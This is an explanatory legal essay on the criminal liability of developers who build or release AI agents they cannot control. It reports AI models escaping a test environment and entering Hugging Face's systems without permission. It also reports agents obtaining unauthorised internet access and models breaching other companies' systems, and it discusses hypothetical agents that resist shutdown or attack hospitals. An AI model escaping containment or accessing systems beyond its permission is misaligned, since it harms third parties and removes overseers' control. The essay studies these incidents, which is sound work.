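Telling an AI agent to commit a crime is not solicitation in the ordinary sense, because the agent is not legally a person. But AI agents can now hire people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a platform on which agents pay humans to run errands, and notes that these people may not know they are taking part in a crime. If a developer used an agent to hire an unwitting courier to deliver a bomb, the Code's example of using an innocent person would fit well, and the developer's own intention would meet the requirement of a guilty mind. If the agent came up with the bombing itself, the developer might have had no such intention, and Krook proposes that developers should sometimes be liable without it.

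### Preparation for terrorism in the UK

Section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* removes many of these obstacles. It applies to anyone who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and who "engages in any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The person need not have chosen a target or method. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, the law of attempt did not cover preparation, conspiracy required an agreement, and both required a plan to commit a specific offence. Someone acting alone who collected useful equipment while still deciding what to attack might have committed neither offence. Parliament wanted section 5 to fill this gap. Lowe, in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, notes that the section lets police consider an arrest while a suspect is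 still preparing.

Renting one server or downloading one model could count as an act of preparation by an AI developer. Such ordinary conduct would prove very little by itself, so the case would depend on the developer's intention, and a declaration might be the prosecution's best evidence of that. But the developer would have to intend something that meets the legal definition of terrorism, and an intention to build uncontrollable AI would not be enough.

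### Whether replacing humanity could be a terrorist cause

Part I of the Terrorism Act 2000 defines terrorism as the use or threat of action that meets three conditions. The action must be of a listed type. The use or threat must be designed to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public or part of it. Its purpose must also be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

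Besides killing, the listed types of action include creating a serious risk to public health or safety and action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. Releasing an agent built to shut down hospital computers would qualify even if nobody wanted a patient to die, but releasing one that merely resisted shutdown would not, unless the release created a serious danger or met another item on the list.

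An ideology of replacing humanity could probably count as a cause. In *'Cause' in the Terrorism Act 2000* (2025), Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and the philosopher Quassim Cassam define a cause as "a shareable vision, promoting commitment and collective action" towards an outcome that its supporters want. They say that a cause must go beyond the merely personal, rest on ideals or values, and guide the actions of people who are willing to make sacrifices for it. Replacing humanity would affect everybody, other people could adopt the idea, and its supporters often base it on a belief that intelligence matters more than biology. Whether supporters would make sacrifices for it depends on the person. A founder who wanted an unstoppable agent only because it might make money would not have a cause.

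The cause need not be realistic. Hall and Cassam distinguish a cause from an objective, using the example of the men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005. The bombers' objective was to kill passengers and their cause was the return of the caliphate, although they could hardly have expected the bombs to bring it closer. A developer could likewise attack a power grid in the cause of machine succession without any prospect of achieving it. Hall and Cassam also think a manifesto is likely to be strong evidence that someone acted for a cause, so a developer's essays would be useful to prosecutors.

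The requirement to influence or intimidate is harder to meet. Someone who wants machines to replace people may have no interest in influencing the government, and may hope that the public won't notice until it is too late. A developer who said "repeal this law or we'll release an agent that shuts down the hospitals" would come much closer to meeting it, because the definition covers threats. So might one who released such an agent to show governments that they cannot regulate AI. The Act waives the requirement for action involving firearms or explosives, so prosecutors would not need to prove it against a developer whose agent was meant to set off bombs.

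Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised the government not to change the definition of terrorism, which he considered wide enough. He recommended that it consider a separate offence of planning a mass-casualty attack without a terrorist motive. In a written answer titled *Terrorism*, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones (2026) accepted the recommendation and said the offence would cover people who intend and plan to kill several others. Prosecutors would not have to prove a developer's ideology or political aims, but they would have to prove an intention to kill.

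### Attempting what may be impossible

Suppose a founder wants to kill everyone and wrongly believes that a model running on his laptop can do it. His lack of means would not necessarily protect him from liability for attempt, because the Model Penal Code judges an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* also allows a conviction for attempting an impossible crime. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought he was handling illegal drugs when the packet held harmless plant material.

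New Jersey is less severe. Its statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, refers to the circumstances as a *reasonable* person would believe them to be, so the founder might escape conviction if no reasonable person would have thought the laptop capable of it. The Model Penal Code deals with hopeless plans after liability is established. If the conduct is inherently unlikely to lead to a crime and neither it nor the defendant presents enough public danger, the court must reduce the grade of the offence or, in an extreme case, may dismiss the prosecution. The founder could argue that his laptop was harmless, but the prosecutor could reply that the founder himself is still a danger because he might have a better model next year.

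Unlike a mistake about the facts, a mistake about the law cannot turn lawful conduct into a criminal attempt. In *R v Taaffe* (1984), a man brought packages into England that he believed contained foreign currency, and he wrongly thought that importing currency was illegal. The packages contained cannabis, but the House of Lords held that he was not guilty of knowingly evading the ban on importing drugs, because his mistaken belief about the law could not make importing currency a crime. If the small team wrongly believes that Parliament has banned AI without off switches and builds its agent anyway, it has not attempted an offence.

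The defence can also cite technical difficulty as evidence that a declaration was only a boast. That argument is harder to make when the declared aim is an AI's escape than when it is human extinction, given the OpenAI breakout in July.

### Deaths that the developer foresees

A developer may want to build an unstoppable AI and not want anybody to die, but be practically certain that people will. Lawyers call this state of mind *oblique intent*. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a cargo plane to collect the insurance, and who doesn't want the crew to die but knows that they will.

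English juries may treat a virtually certain result as intended. In the leading case, *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had thrown his baby son in a temper. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter because the trial judge had told the jury that foreseeing a "substantial risk" of serious injury could be enough. For attempted murder, the virtually certain result must be death, not just serious injury. The developer in this example could therefore be guilty of attempted murder once they go beyond mere preparation.

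Under the Model Penal Code, a developer who has released an AI, believing that it will kill without any further action by the developer, can be guilty of attempted murder even without wanting anyone to die. If the developer is still building the AI, the Code requires a purpose to kill. Hawaii has removed much of this difference. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* covers a substantial step in conduct "intended or known to cause" the result, so a developer there who knew the AI would kill could be liable while still building it, even without a purpose to kill.

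Real developers are rarely so certain. A developer might think that people will certainly die if the system works, but that it probably won't work. The same could be true of the insurance bomber if his detonator was unreliable, and it would be odd to acquit him because his bomb was likely to fail. In 1993 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, proposed treating a result as intended when the person knew it would happen if they achieved their main purpose. Parliament has not enacted that definition, but a court might reach the same conclusion.

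A developer who thinks that even a successful AI might be harmless is in a different position. Even Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far from practical certainty. A risk of that size might support a finding of recklessness, but recklessness about death is generally not enough for an attempt. Colorado is an exception. In *People v. Thomas* (1986), its supreme court upheld a conviction for attempted reckless manslaughter against a man who had shot and wounded someone he was chasing. He had already fired, so the case is of limited help in prosecuting a company that is still training a model.

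Under the Code, a developer's conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A developer who plans to release an agent that attacks hospitals if investors agree therefore has a criminal purpose, while one who plans to release an agent if tests show that it cannot hurt anyone does not.

### The first act that could create liability

The essayist has committed none of these offences by writing essays. The essayist could become liable for solicitation by sending a particular reader a request to commit a specific crime, such as loading a destructive agent onto a hospital's computers. Under the Model Penal Code, this would be true even if a spam filter kept the message from the reader. If the essayist intended to assist terrorism, the first payment towards the reader's equipment could be an offence under section 5. Whether the essays themselves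 could amount to criminal incitement is a question of free speech law.

If the small team plans only what it has announced, renting computing power is a step towards something lawful. But if the members agree that the agent will break into other people's machines when it can no longer pay for servers, they could be liable for conspiracy. In England, that liability could begin with the agreement. Under the Model Penal Code, it could begin with the first overt act, which might be the rental contract. A founder working alone could not commit conspiracy, but he could be liable for attempt. He might first become liable in the US when he finished building the break-in tools, and in England when he was about to use them.

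The large company wants to keep control, so its agreements and training runs lack a criminal purpose. Under the Code, liability for attempted murder could begin when the company's leaders released a system they were practically certain would kill. In England it could begin with the final steps before release, and in Hawaii perhaps with an order to start training. If the leaders sincerely believed that the chance of deaths was one in ten, even the release would not be attempted murder, and prosecutors would need an offence for which creating a risk is enough.

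## Crimes of creating danger or damaging computers

Reckless endangerment is the simplest crime of creating danger. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. A man who drops bricks off a motorway bridge without looking is guilty even if he hits no cars and never wanted to. The Code's maximum sentence is a year in prison, though some states punish the worst cases more heavily.

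Recklessness under the Code requires awareness of the risk and a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knows the operation may kill them, but isn't reckless.

The danger generally has to be real as well. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania appeals court held that pointing an unloaded gun at people did not endanger them. A founder who wrongly believes that the model on his laptop can kill everyone might therefore be guilty of attempt but not of endangerment. The small team has a similar defence, however alarming its announcement, if its agent can do little more than rent servers and post messages, because nobody is then in danger of death.

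The large company is more exposed to these charges, because its systems may be powerful enough to kill people and the danger could begin long before release. If a model can get out of a test environment, running the test may itself be the dangerous act.

England has no general offence of reckless endangerment, but its offence of public nuisance covers some of the same ground. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly create a risk of serious harm to the public or part of it. Serious harm includes death, injury and damage to property, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Prosecutors have used the section mainly against disruptive protesters, but its wording does not limit it to them. A company could argue that its research gave it a "reasonable excuse", which is a defence.

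### Causing or risking a catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the Code covers larger disasters caused by explosions, fires, floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, releases of poison gas or radioactive material, or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Pennsylvania's statute repeats those words. New Jersey makes it a crime to cause widespread injury or damage "in any manner".

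The maximum sentence depends on the defendant's state of mind and on whether the disaster happened:

| Law | Caused purposely or knowingly | Caused recklessly | Risked recklessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code § 220.2 | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Pennsylvania, 18 Pa.C.S. § 3302 | 20 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| New Jersey, N.J.S.A. 2C:17-2 | 10 years | 5 years | 18 months |

If a disaster has occurred, proof of purpose or knowledge doubles the maximum sentence. Before a disaster, only the last column applies, and it has a single grade. But a developer who intends a catastrophe and has taken a substantial step towards it could be charged with *attempting* to cause one. Pennsylvania generally grades an attempt as severely as the completed crime, so the maximum there would rise from seven years to twenty. A declaration would have this effect only if it showed that the developer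 intended to cause the disaster, not merely to give up control.

It is debatable whether software is a "means" of catastrophe. Courts often read the general words at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before them. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying records and similar evidence, even though a fish is literally tangible. A defence lawyer could argue that "any other means" covers only physical forces like floods and poison gas, not computer programs. The prosecutor would answer that an AI controlling a dam can cause a flood, and that the phrase would be pointless if it covered only the means already listed.

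New Jersey avoids much of this difficulty because its offence of creating a risk does not specify how the risk must be created. It also sets a low threshold for widespread injury or damage, which it defines as serious injury to five people, or damage to five homes or to one building that would normally hold 25 people. Showing that an AI agent was likely to disable the equipment in one intensive care ward might be enough, and a prosecutor would not have to persuade a jury that AI might end the world.

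The Code also punishes some failures to act. A person who has caused or agreed to an act that threatens a catastrophe commits a misdemeanour by knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A developer who learned that its dangerous agent had escaped would therefore have to take reasonable measures to prevent a catastrophe. The small team might argue that it could do nothing without an off switch, but it had chosen not to build one.

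### Dangers with no precedent

The disasters that people most fear from AI have never happened, which makes these offences harder to use. American courts are used to punishing kinds of conduct that have killed before, such as firing a gun into the air or building a bridge from bad steel. They are much less willing to speculate about new ways people might die. A prosecutor alleging a new danger therefore has to compare it to a known one, and lawyers can dispute how close the comparison must be. Racing a speedboat among swimmers is probably close enough to racing a car through a crowded town, but it is less obvious that training a neural network is.

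Supporters of a prosecution can compare AI development to careless work on a safety-critical system, such as a bridge. They can also point to suicides and killings in which chatbots allegedly played a part, or compare the developer to the owner of a dangerous animal who leaves the cage unlocked.

A dangerous animal is the best comparison for loss of control, but the danger from an escaped tiger is well understood, unlike the danger from an uncontrolled AI. Engineers have long-established standards for judging a bridge, whereas the standards for advanced AI are new and disputed. The deaths linked to chatbots show that AI can contribute to harm, but they are weak evidence that a system will escape and attack strangers, because they involved people acting after conversations with a machine.

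No legal rule requires an earlier victim, however. In *United States v. Lanier* (1997), a case about a judge who had sexually assaulted women at his courthouse, the Supreme Court held that people can have fair warning that conduct is criminal without an earlier case on "fundamentally similar" facts. In *People v. Hall* (2000), Colorado's supreme court held that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is well below fifty per cent. The defendant was a skier who lost control at high speed and killed a man on the slope below. The lower courts had dismissed the manslaughter charge because skiing too fast was unlikely to kill anyone, but the state supreme court reinstated it.

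On that reasoning, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would easily be high enough if a jury accepted it. But a probability is difficult to prove beyond reasonable doubt when there are no past cases to count. The risk from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers is easy to calculate, but experts disagree about the risk from superintelligence. Hubinger also said that the danger did not come from present models, so his estimate would not show that training today's models was reckless.

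A prosecutor would do better to choose a smaller and more familiar danger, that AI agents will break into other people's computers, as they have already done. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's models had breached the systems of three companies since April, and that a Meta model hacked another company during a test. After these incidents, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody had imagined the danger.

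### Damage to computers

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1030(a)(5) of title 18 of the US Code contains three offences of damaging a computer, each requiring a different state of mind:

- Under paragraph (A), a person knowingly sends a program, code or command and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The maximum for a first offence is usually ten years if the harm is serious enough, and it can reach life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.
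- Under paragraph (B), a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The maximum is five years if the harm is serious enough.
- Under paragraph (C), a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, with no need for any fault about the damage. The maximum is one year.

None of the three paragraphs covers a developer who recklessly releases an agent that goes on to hack somebody. Paragraph (A) requires intentional damage, though not access by the developer. Paragraphs (B) and (C) cover unintended damage, but only if the developer intended the unauthorised access.

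In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He had not meant to damage anything, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). He had intended the worm to enter computers without permission, and the law at the time did not also require him to intend the damage.

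Like Morris's worm, the small team's agent would copy itself from machine to machine, but it would pay for them. The team would be in Morris's position only if it intended the agent to break into computers, perhaps when the money ran out. Suspecting that the agent might do so would not be enough.

Section 3ZA of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, added in 2015, can apply before any damage occurs. The defendant must do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised. The act must cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The defendant must intend that damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or creates a significant risk of serious harm to national security or to people's lives or health.

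Under the section, causing an act counts as doing it, so a developer could commit the offence through an agent. But the developer would still have to know that the act was unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap here and asks whether and when the law should punish someone who releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but that the question was more complex for an autonomous agent. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, noted that Hugging Face had counted about 17,000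 actions, carried out rapidly with little or no human direction. It is hard to attribute any one of these actions to a person with a guilty mind.

An AI is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to find the required mental state among OpenAI's staff. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq explains that a corporation's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". If that is right, nobody at the company intended to access Hugging Face's computers, and the charges under section 1030(a)(5) fail.

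Recklessness is a closer question. According to OpenAI's account, one team saw in late May that an agent was getting internet access it was not supposed to have, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what had been happening. Outsiders had some warning too. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that a May paper with OpenAI co-authors had documented models taking the same hacking test and looking for weaknesses other than the ones they had been assigned.

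In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. A prosecutor could try this with the team that saw the signs in May and the managers who let testing resume in July. But recklessness means *consciously* disregarding a risk, and a company probably cannot do that if none of its employees understood the risk. Combining their knowledge would certainly not establish an intention to hack Hugging Face.

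A recent civil case on AI agents complicates the question of access. On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled on an AI shopping agent made by Perplexity that Amazon wanted to keep off its website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer "accessed" Amazon's computers. That protects Perplexity, but it may not help OpenAI, which was both the developer and the user because it had set the agents their tasks. OpenAI could reply that none of those tasks was to visit Hugging Face.

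*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written after the intrusion, proposes that the law treat an AI's actions as those of the company deploying it. If an offence required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. One commenter objected that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another doubted that prosecutors would charge OpenAI even if a human employee had carried out the hack, since they rarely charge companies over a single employee's misconduct.

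No criminal charges over the intrusion had become public by early December 2026. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement, according to the legal news site Above the Law, and the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He did not have to prove that the risk was substantial or that anyone knew about it, as a prosecutor alleging criminal recklessness would.

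Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, but the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group is suing under California's anti-hacking law and wants an order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The complaint also cites AB 316, a California statute that prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. The statute removes that defence in a civil case, but a criminal charge would still require proof of a guilty mind.

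### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The investigation concerns the shooting, not a loss of control over AI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites the Florida rule that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder."

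ChatGPT is not a person, and Florida law generally requires an accomplice to intend that the crime take place. The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence, its organisation charts and lists of the people who work on ChatGPT. Those records could help prosecutors find out who knew what, but it is hard to imagine that any employee wanted the shooting to happen. Florida also has an offence of exposing another person to injury through "culpable negligence", which does not require that intent but is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 60 days in jail.

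In a June statement, the Florida Attorney General described the criminal investigation as "ongoing". *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still referred to possible criminal charges on 29 September. No charges had become public by early December.

Florida has raised the Hugging Face intrusion in a separate civil case. Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June for negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other things. In September he asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that his motion cites the intrusion. That month he also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes, according to Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.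 The proposal suggests that he doubts existing law is enough.

### Whether an admission proves recklessness

Florida's lawyers have already used the defendants' public statements in the civil case. They wrote that OpenAI and Sam Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In a criminal case, a company's admission that it may lose control of its AI could help both sides, because it could help prove some elements of recklessness but would not prove them all.

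The admission is strong evidence that the company knew of a risk, but to prove endangerment, the prosecution must show that the company was aware of a danger of death or serious injury. A vague admission such as "We may lose control" may not be enough, because it could mean that a model will cheat on its tests, steal a password or kill people. An admission that mentions human extinction is much more useful to a prosecutor.

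The company would then point to its precautions. These could reduce the risk and persuade a jury that the company had not grossly departed from proper conduct, but they would not show that it was unaware of the risk that remained. In the English case of *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1986), a martial arts enthusiast broke a shop window while showing off to his friends by aiming a kick just short of it. He said he had allowed a margin of two inches. The court held that he was reckless because he had recognised the risk and merely reduced it. He would have had a better defence if he had sincerely believed that no risk remained, but a company that keeps telling the public it may lose control can hardly claim to believe that.

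The large company has a better reason for taking its risk than a man showing off to his friends. It hopes to develop new medicines, and it may argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would build the AI first. The argument about rivals is weaker, since a driver in a street race can't excuse his speed by saying the other drivers were speeding too. A jury would also want to know whether the company could have pursued the same benefits more slowly or with better containment.

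The company's conduct after a warning may matter more than its admission. *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005) arose after a Philadelphia pier collapsed with a nightclub on it, killing three women. Prosecutors had evidence that the men in charge knew the pier was failing and opened the club anyway. Pennsylvania's supreme court allowed a charge of risking a catastrophe to go ahead. By contrast, Walker and Lotz report that in 2026 OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause is evidence of care, but resuming without those safeguards would count against the company.

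Punishing only known risks also gives developers a reason not to look for them. A commenter on the no-fault proposal made this point about civil negligence, where a company's own test results can be used to show that it should have known of a risk. The incentive is stronger with recklessness, because a developer who never runs the test may never be aware of the risk, as the crime requires. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes alarming results could be easier to prosecute than a rival that does neither.

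## File-sharing and cryptocurrency developers who gave up control

Courts have not yet dealt with a developer who deliberately released an AI that nobody could stop, but they have dealt with similar cases involving simpler software. Some developers wrote file-sharing programs that would keep working even if the company behind them closed. Others wrote programs for moving cryptocurrency and then gave up the power to change them. Several had described their aims in emails, chats or recorded calls, and their opponents used those statements against them.

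### Grokster and the inducement rule

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let users copy files directly between their computers. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of its users' music, which made it easy for a court to shut down. The two newer companies had no central index, so they couldn't see who was copying what. The trial judge noted that users could have kept sharing files with little interruption even if both companies had switched off all their machines.

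Film studios and record companies sued, and *MGM v. Grokster* reached the US Supreme Court in 2005. According to the judgment, a statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted.

The companies relied on a 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some customers would use the machine to infringe copyright, but the Court had refused to hold it liable because the machine also had substantial lawful uses. File-sharing software had lawful uses too, and the lower courts ruled for the companies.

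The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice David Souter explained that the Betamax decision stops courts from *presuming* an unlawful purpose from a product's design, but does not require them to ignore evidence of one. Under the inducement rule, anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that users then commit. The copyright owner must show that object by "clear expression or other affirmative steps".

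StreamCast's own statements were unusually good evidence of its purpose. It had drafted advertisements asking Napster's users what they would do if the courts shut Napster down. When StreamCast launched a program for those users, its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news. It didn't matter whether StreamCast had ever published the advertisements. Souter wrote that the function of a message in an inducement case is to prove the defendant's unlawful purpose from the defendant's own statements, and an unpublished draft can do that too.

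Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising when people copied more. Souter thought these facts strengthened the case. But he added in a footnote that failing to filter would not be enough for liability on its own if the product had substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the makers of video recorders would have had to police their customers, which the Betamax decision had not required.

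A court could treat a missing off switch in much the same way, as a precaution the developer chose not to take. The omission would count against a developer who had also stated an unlawful purpose, but it would prove little without such a statement.

English law is narrower. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued over a twin-deck cassette machine whose advertising promoted fast copying. The House of Lords held that Amstrad was not liable, because a defendant must generally persuade an individual to commit a particular infringement, and Amstrad had only advertised to the public.

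### Aimster and wilful blindness

Users of Aimster, another file-sharing service, swapped music in encrypted messages. Its owner, John Deep, argued that the encryption kept him from knowing what they copied. Posner rejected this argument in *In re Aimster* (2003), holding that "willful blindness is knowledge". He compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to work under the bonnet of his car during a delivery so that he could deny having seen it.

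The Supreme Court later set out a two-part test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

Deep had plenty of reason to suspect his users of infringement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003), the service's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples. But Posner said that encryption is not wrongful in itself, because privacy is valuable, and that a service is not liable merely because some customers use its encryption to hide infringement.

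TEE_HEE's developers, whose agent posted on Twitter from a sealed part of a computer, also arranged not to see what their software was doing, but for an innocent reason. A developer who strongly suspected that an agent would steal passwords, and sealed it to avoid finding out, would be much more like Deep.

The doctrine of wilful blindness also reduces what a developer can gain by not testing a model. If engineers are fairly sure that a test will show an agent breaking into other computers, and managers cancel the test for that reason, a court could treat the managers as knowing about the break-ins. The doctrine would not apply to a company that never suspected anything. It would be harder to apply to an escape that might happen next year, because there is not yet a fact to avoid learning.

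### What Cox left of these rules

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made knowledge less important in copyright cases. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement on its network. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

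In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

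In the guest post *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), law professor Tyler Ochoa writes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a defendant was liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement. If so, wilful blindness matters much less in this area, because it proves only knowledge. Aimster might still lose today because of its tutorial, or because, according to Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses*, it apparently never offered evidence that anyone used its system lawfully. Wilful blindness remains important for crimes that require knowledge.

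*Cox* makes a developer's statements of purpose more important, because knowledge of infringement can no longer substitute for them. The case also shows that embarrassing statements don't always express a purpose. The record companies pointed to Cox employees who had complained about the notices and wanted to protect subscription revenue. Those employees had shown little concern about infringement, but they had not encouraged anyone to commit it.

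Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She would have left room for aiding-and-abetting liability. Under that doctrine, she wrote, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, could be liable even without wanting the shooting. She objected that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who said his last provider had cut him off for piracy.

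The hypothetical large company resembles Cox. It knows that its product may do harm, says so, and takes some precautions. *Cox* is a copyright decision and would not bind a court hearing a claim about deaths or injuries, but a lawyer who wanted to extend the inducement rule to AI would have to explain why its limit in *Cox* should not also apply.

### Ooki DAO and the handover to token holders

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose software let people place leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. US law required a business offering such trades to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, but bZeroX had not. In August 2021 the company transferred control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a program. The group later took the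 name Ooki DAO.

Kistner told members on a call that the transfer would prepare them for new regulation. He said that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

The CFTC quoted this remark in September 2022, when it announced a settlement in which bZeroX and its founders paid $250,000. On the same day it sued the DAO, arguing that the token holders who had voted on how to run the software formed an unincorporated association, which the law can treat as a single body even though it isn't registered as a company. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented because she thought Congress had not authorised the agency to base liability on voting.

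Because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, Judge William Orrick accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true and entered a default judgment in June 2023. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the statute, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered it to stop trading and take down its website. The judgment was against the association, and he did not decide whether each voter was personally liable. In a separate lawsuit over a hack, another federal judge ruled that the victims could try to prove that the DAO was a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for its debts.

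The founders had transferred control without eliminating it, because the token holders could still vote to change the software. The remark also mattered less legally than its fame suggests, since the CFTC did not have to prove a guilty mind to show that bZeroX and the DAO had offered trades without registering. Kistner's words mainly made it harder to deny that the handover was an attempt to avoid the rules.

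### Tornado Cash and software that no one can alter

The developers of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, gave up some of their control over it. A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets each withdraw their share to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, run Tornado Cash's pools, and in 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts.

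People used the mixer for privacy and to hide stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. North Korean hackers had stolen some of that money.

Six users challenged the sanctions and won in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. A federal appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from using the contracts. Judge Don Willett accepted that the ruling left a gap in the law but said Congress would have to fill it. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal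 in court*.

The code fell outside the statute, which covered only property, because its developers had given up control and no one could own it. The same reasoning could make it harder for a government to use the statute against an AI agent that had escaped its makers, since the lack of control that made the agent dangerous might also mean that no one owned it. A statute that covered conduct or systems as well as property could avoid this problem.

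The court in *Van Loon* did not decide whether the people who wrote the code had committed a crime. Federal prosecutors had charged one of them, Roman Storm, with three counts of conspiracy. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* describes the jury's split decision on 6 August 2025.

| Alleged conspiracy | Result | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| To commit money laundering | No verdict | 20 years |
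| To operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty | 5 years |
| To violate US sanctions | No verdict | 20 years |

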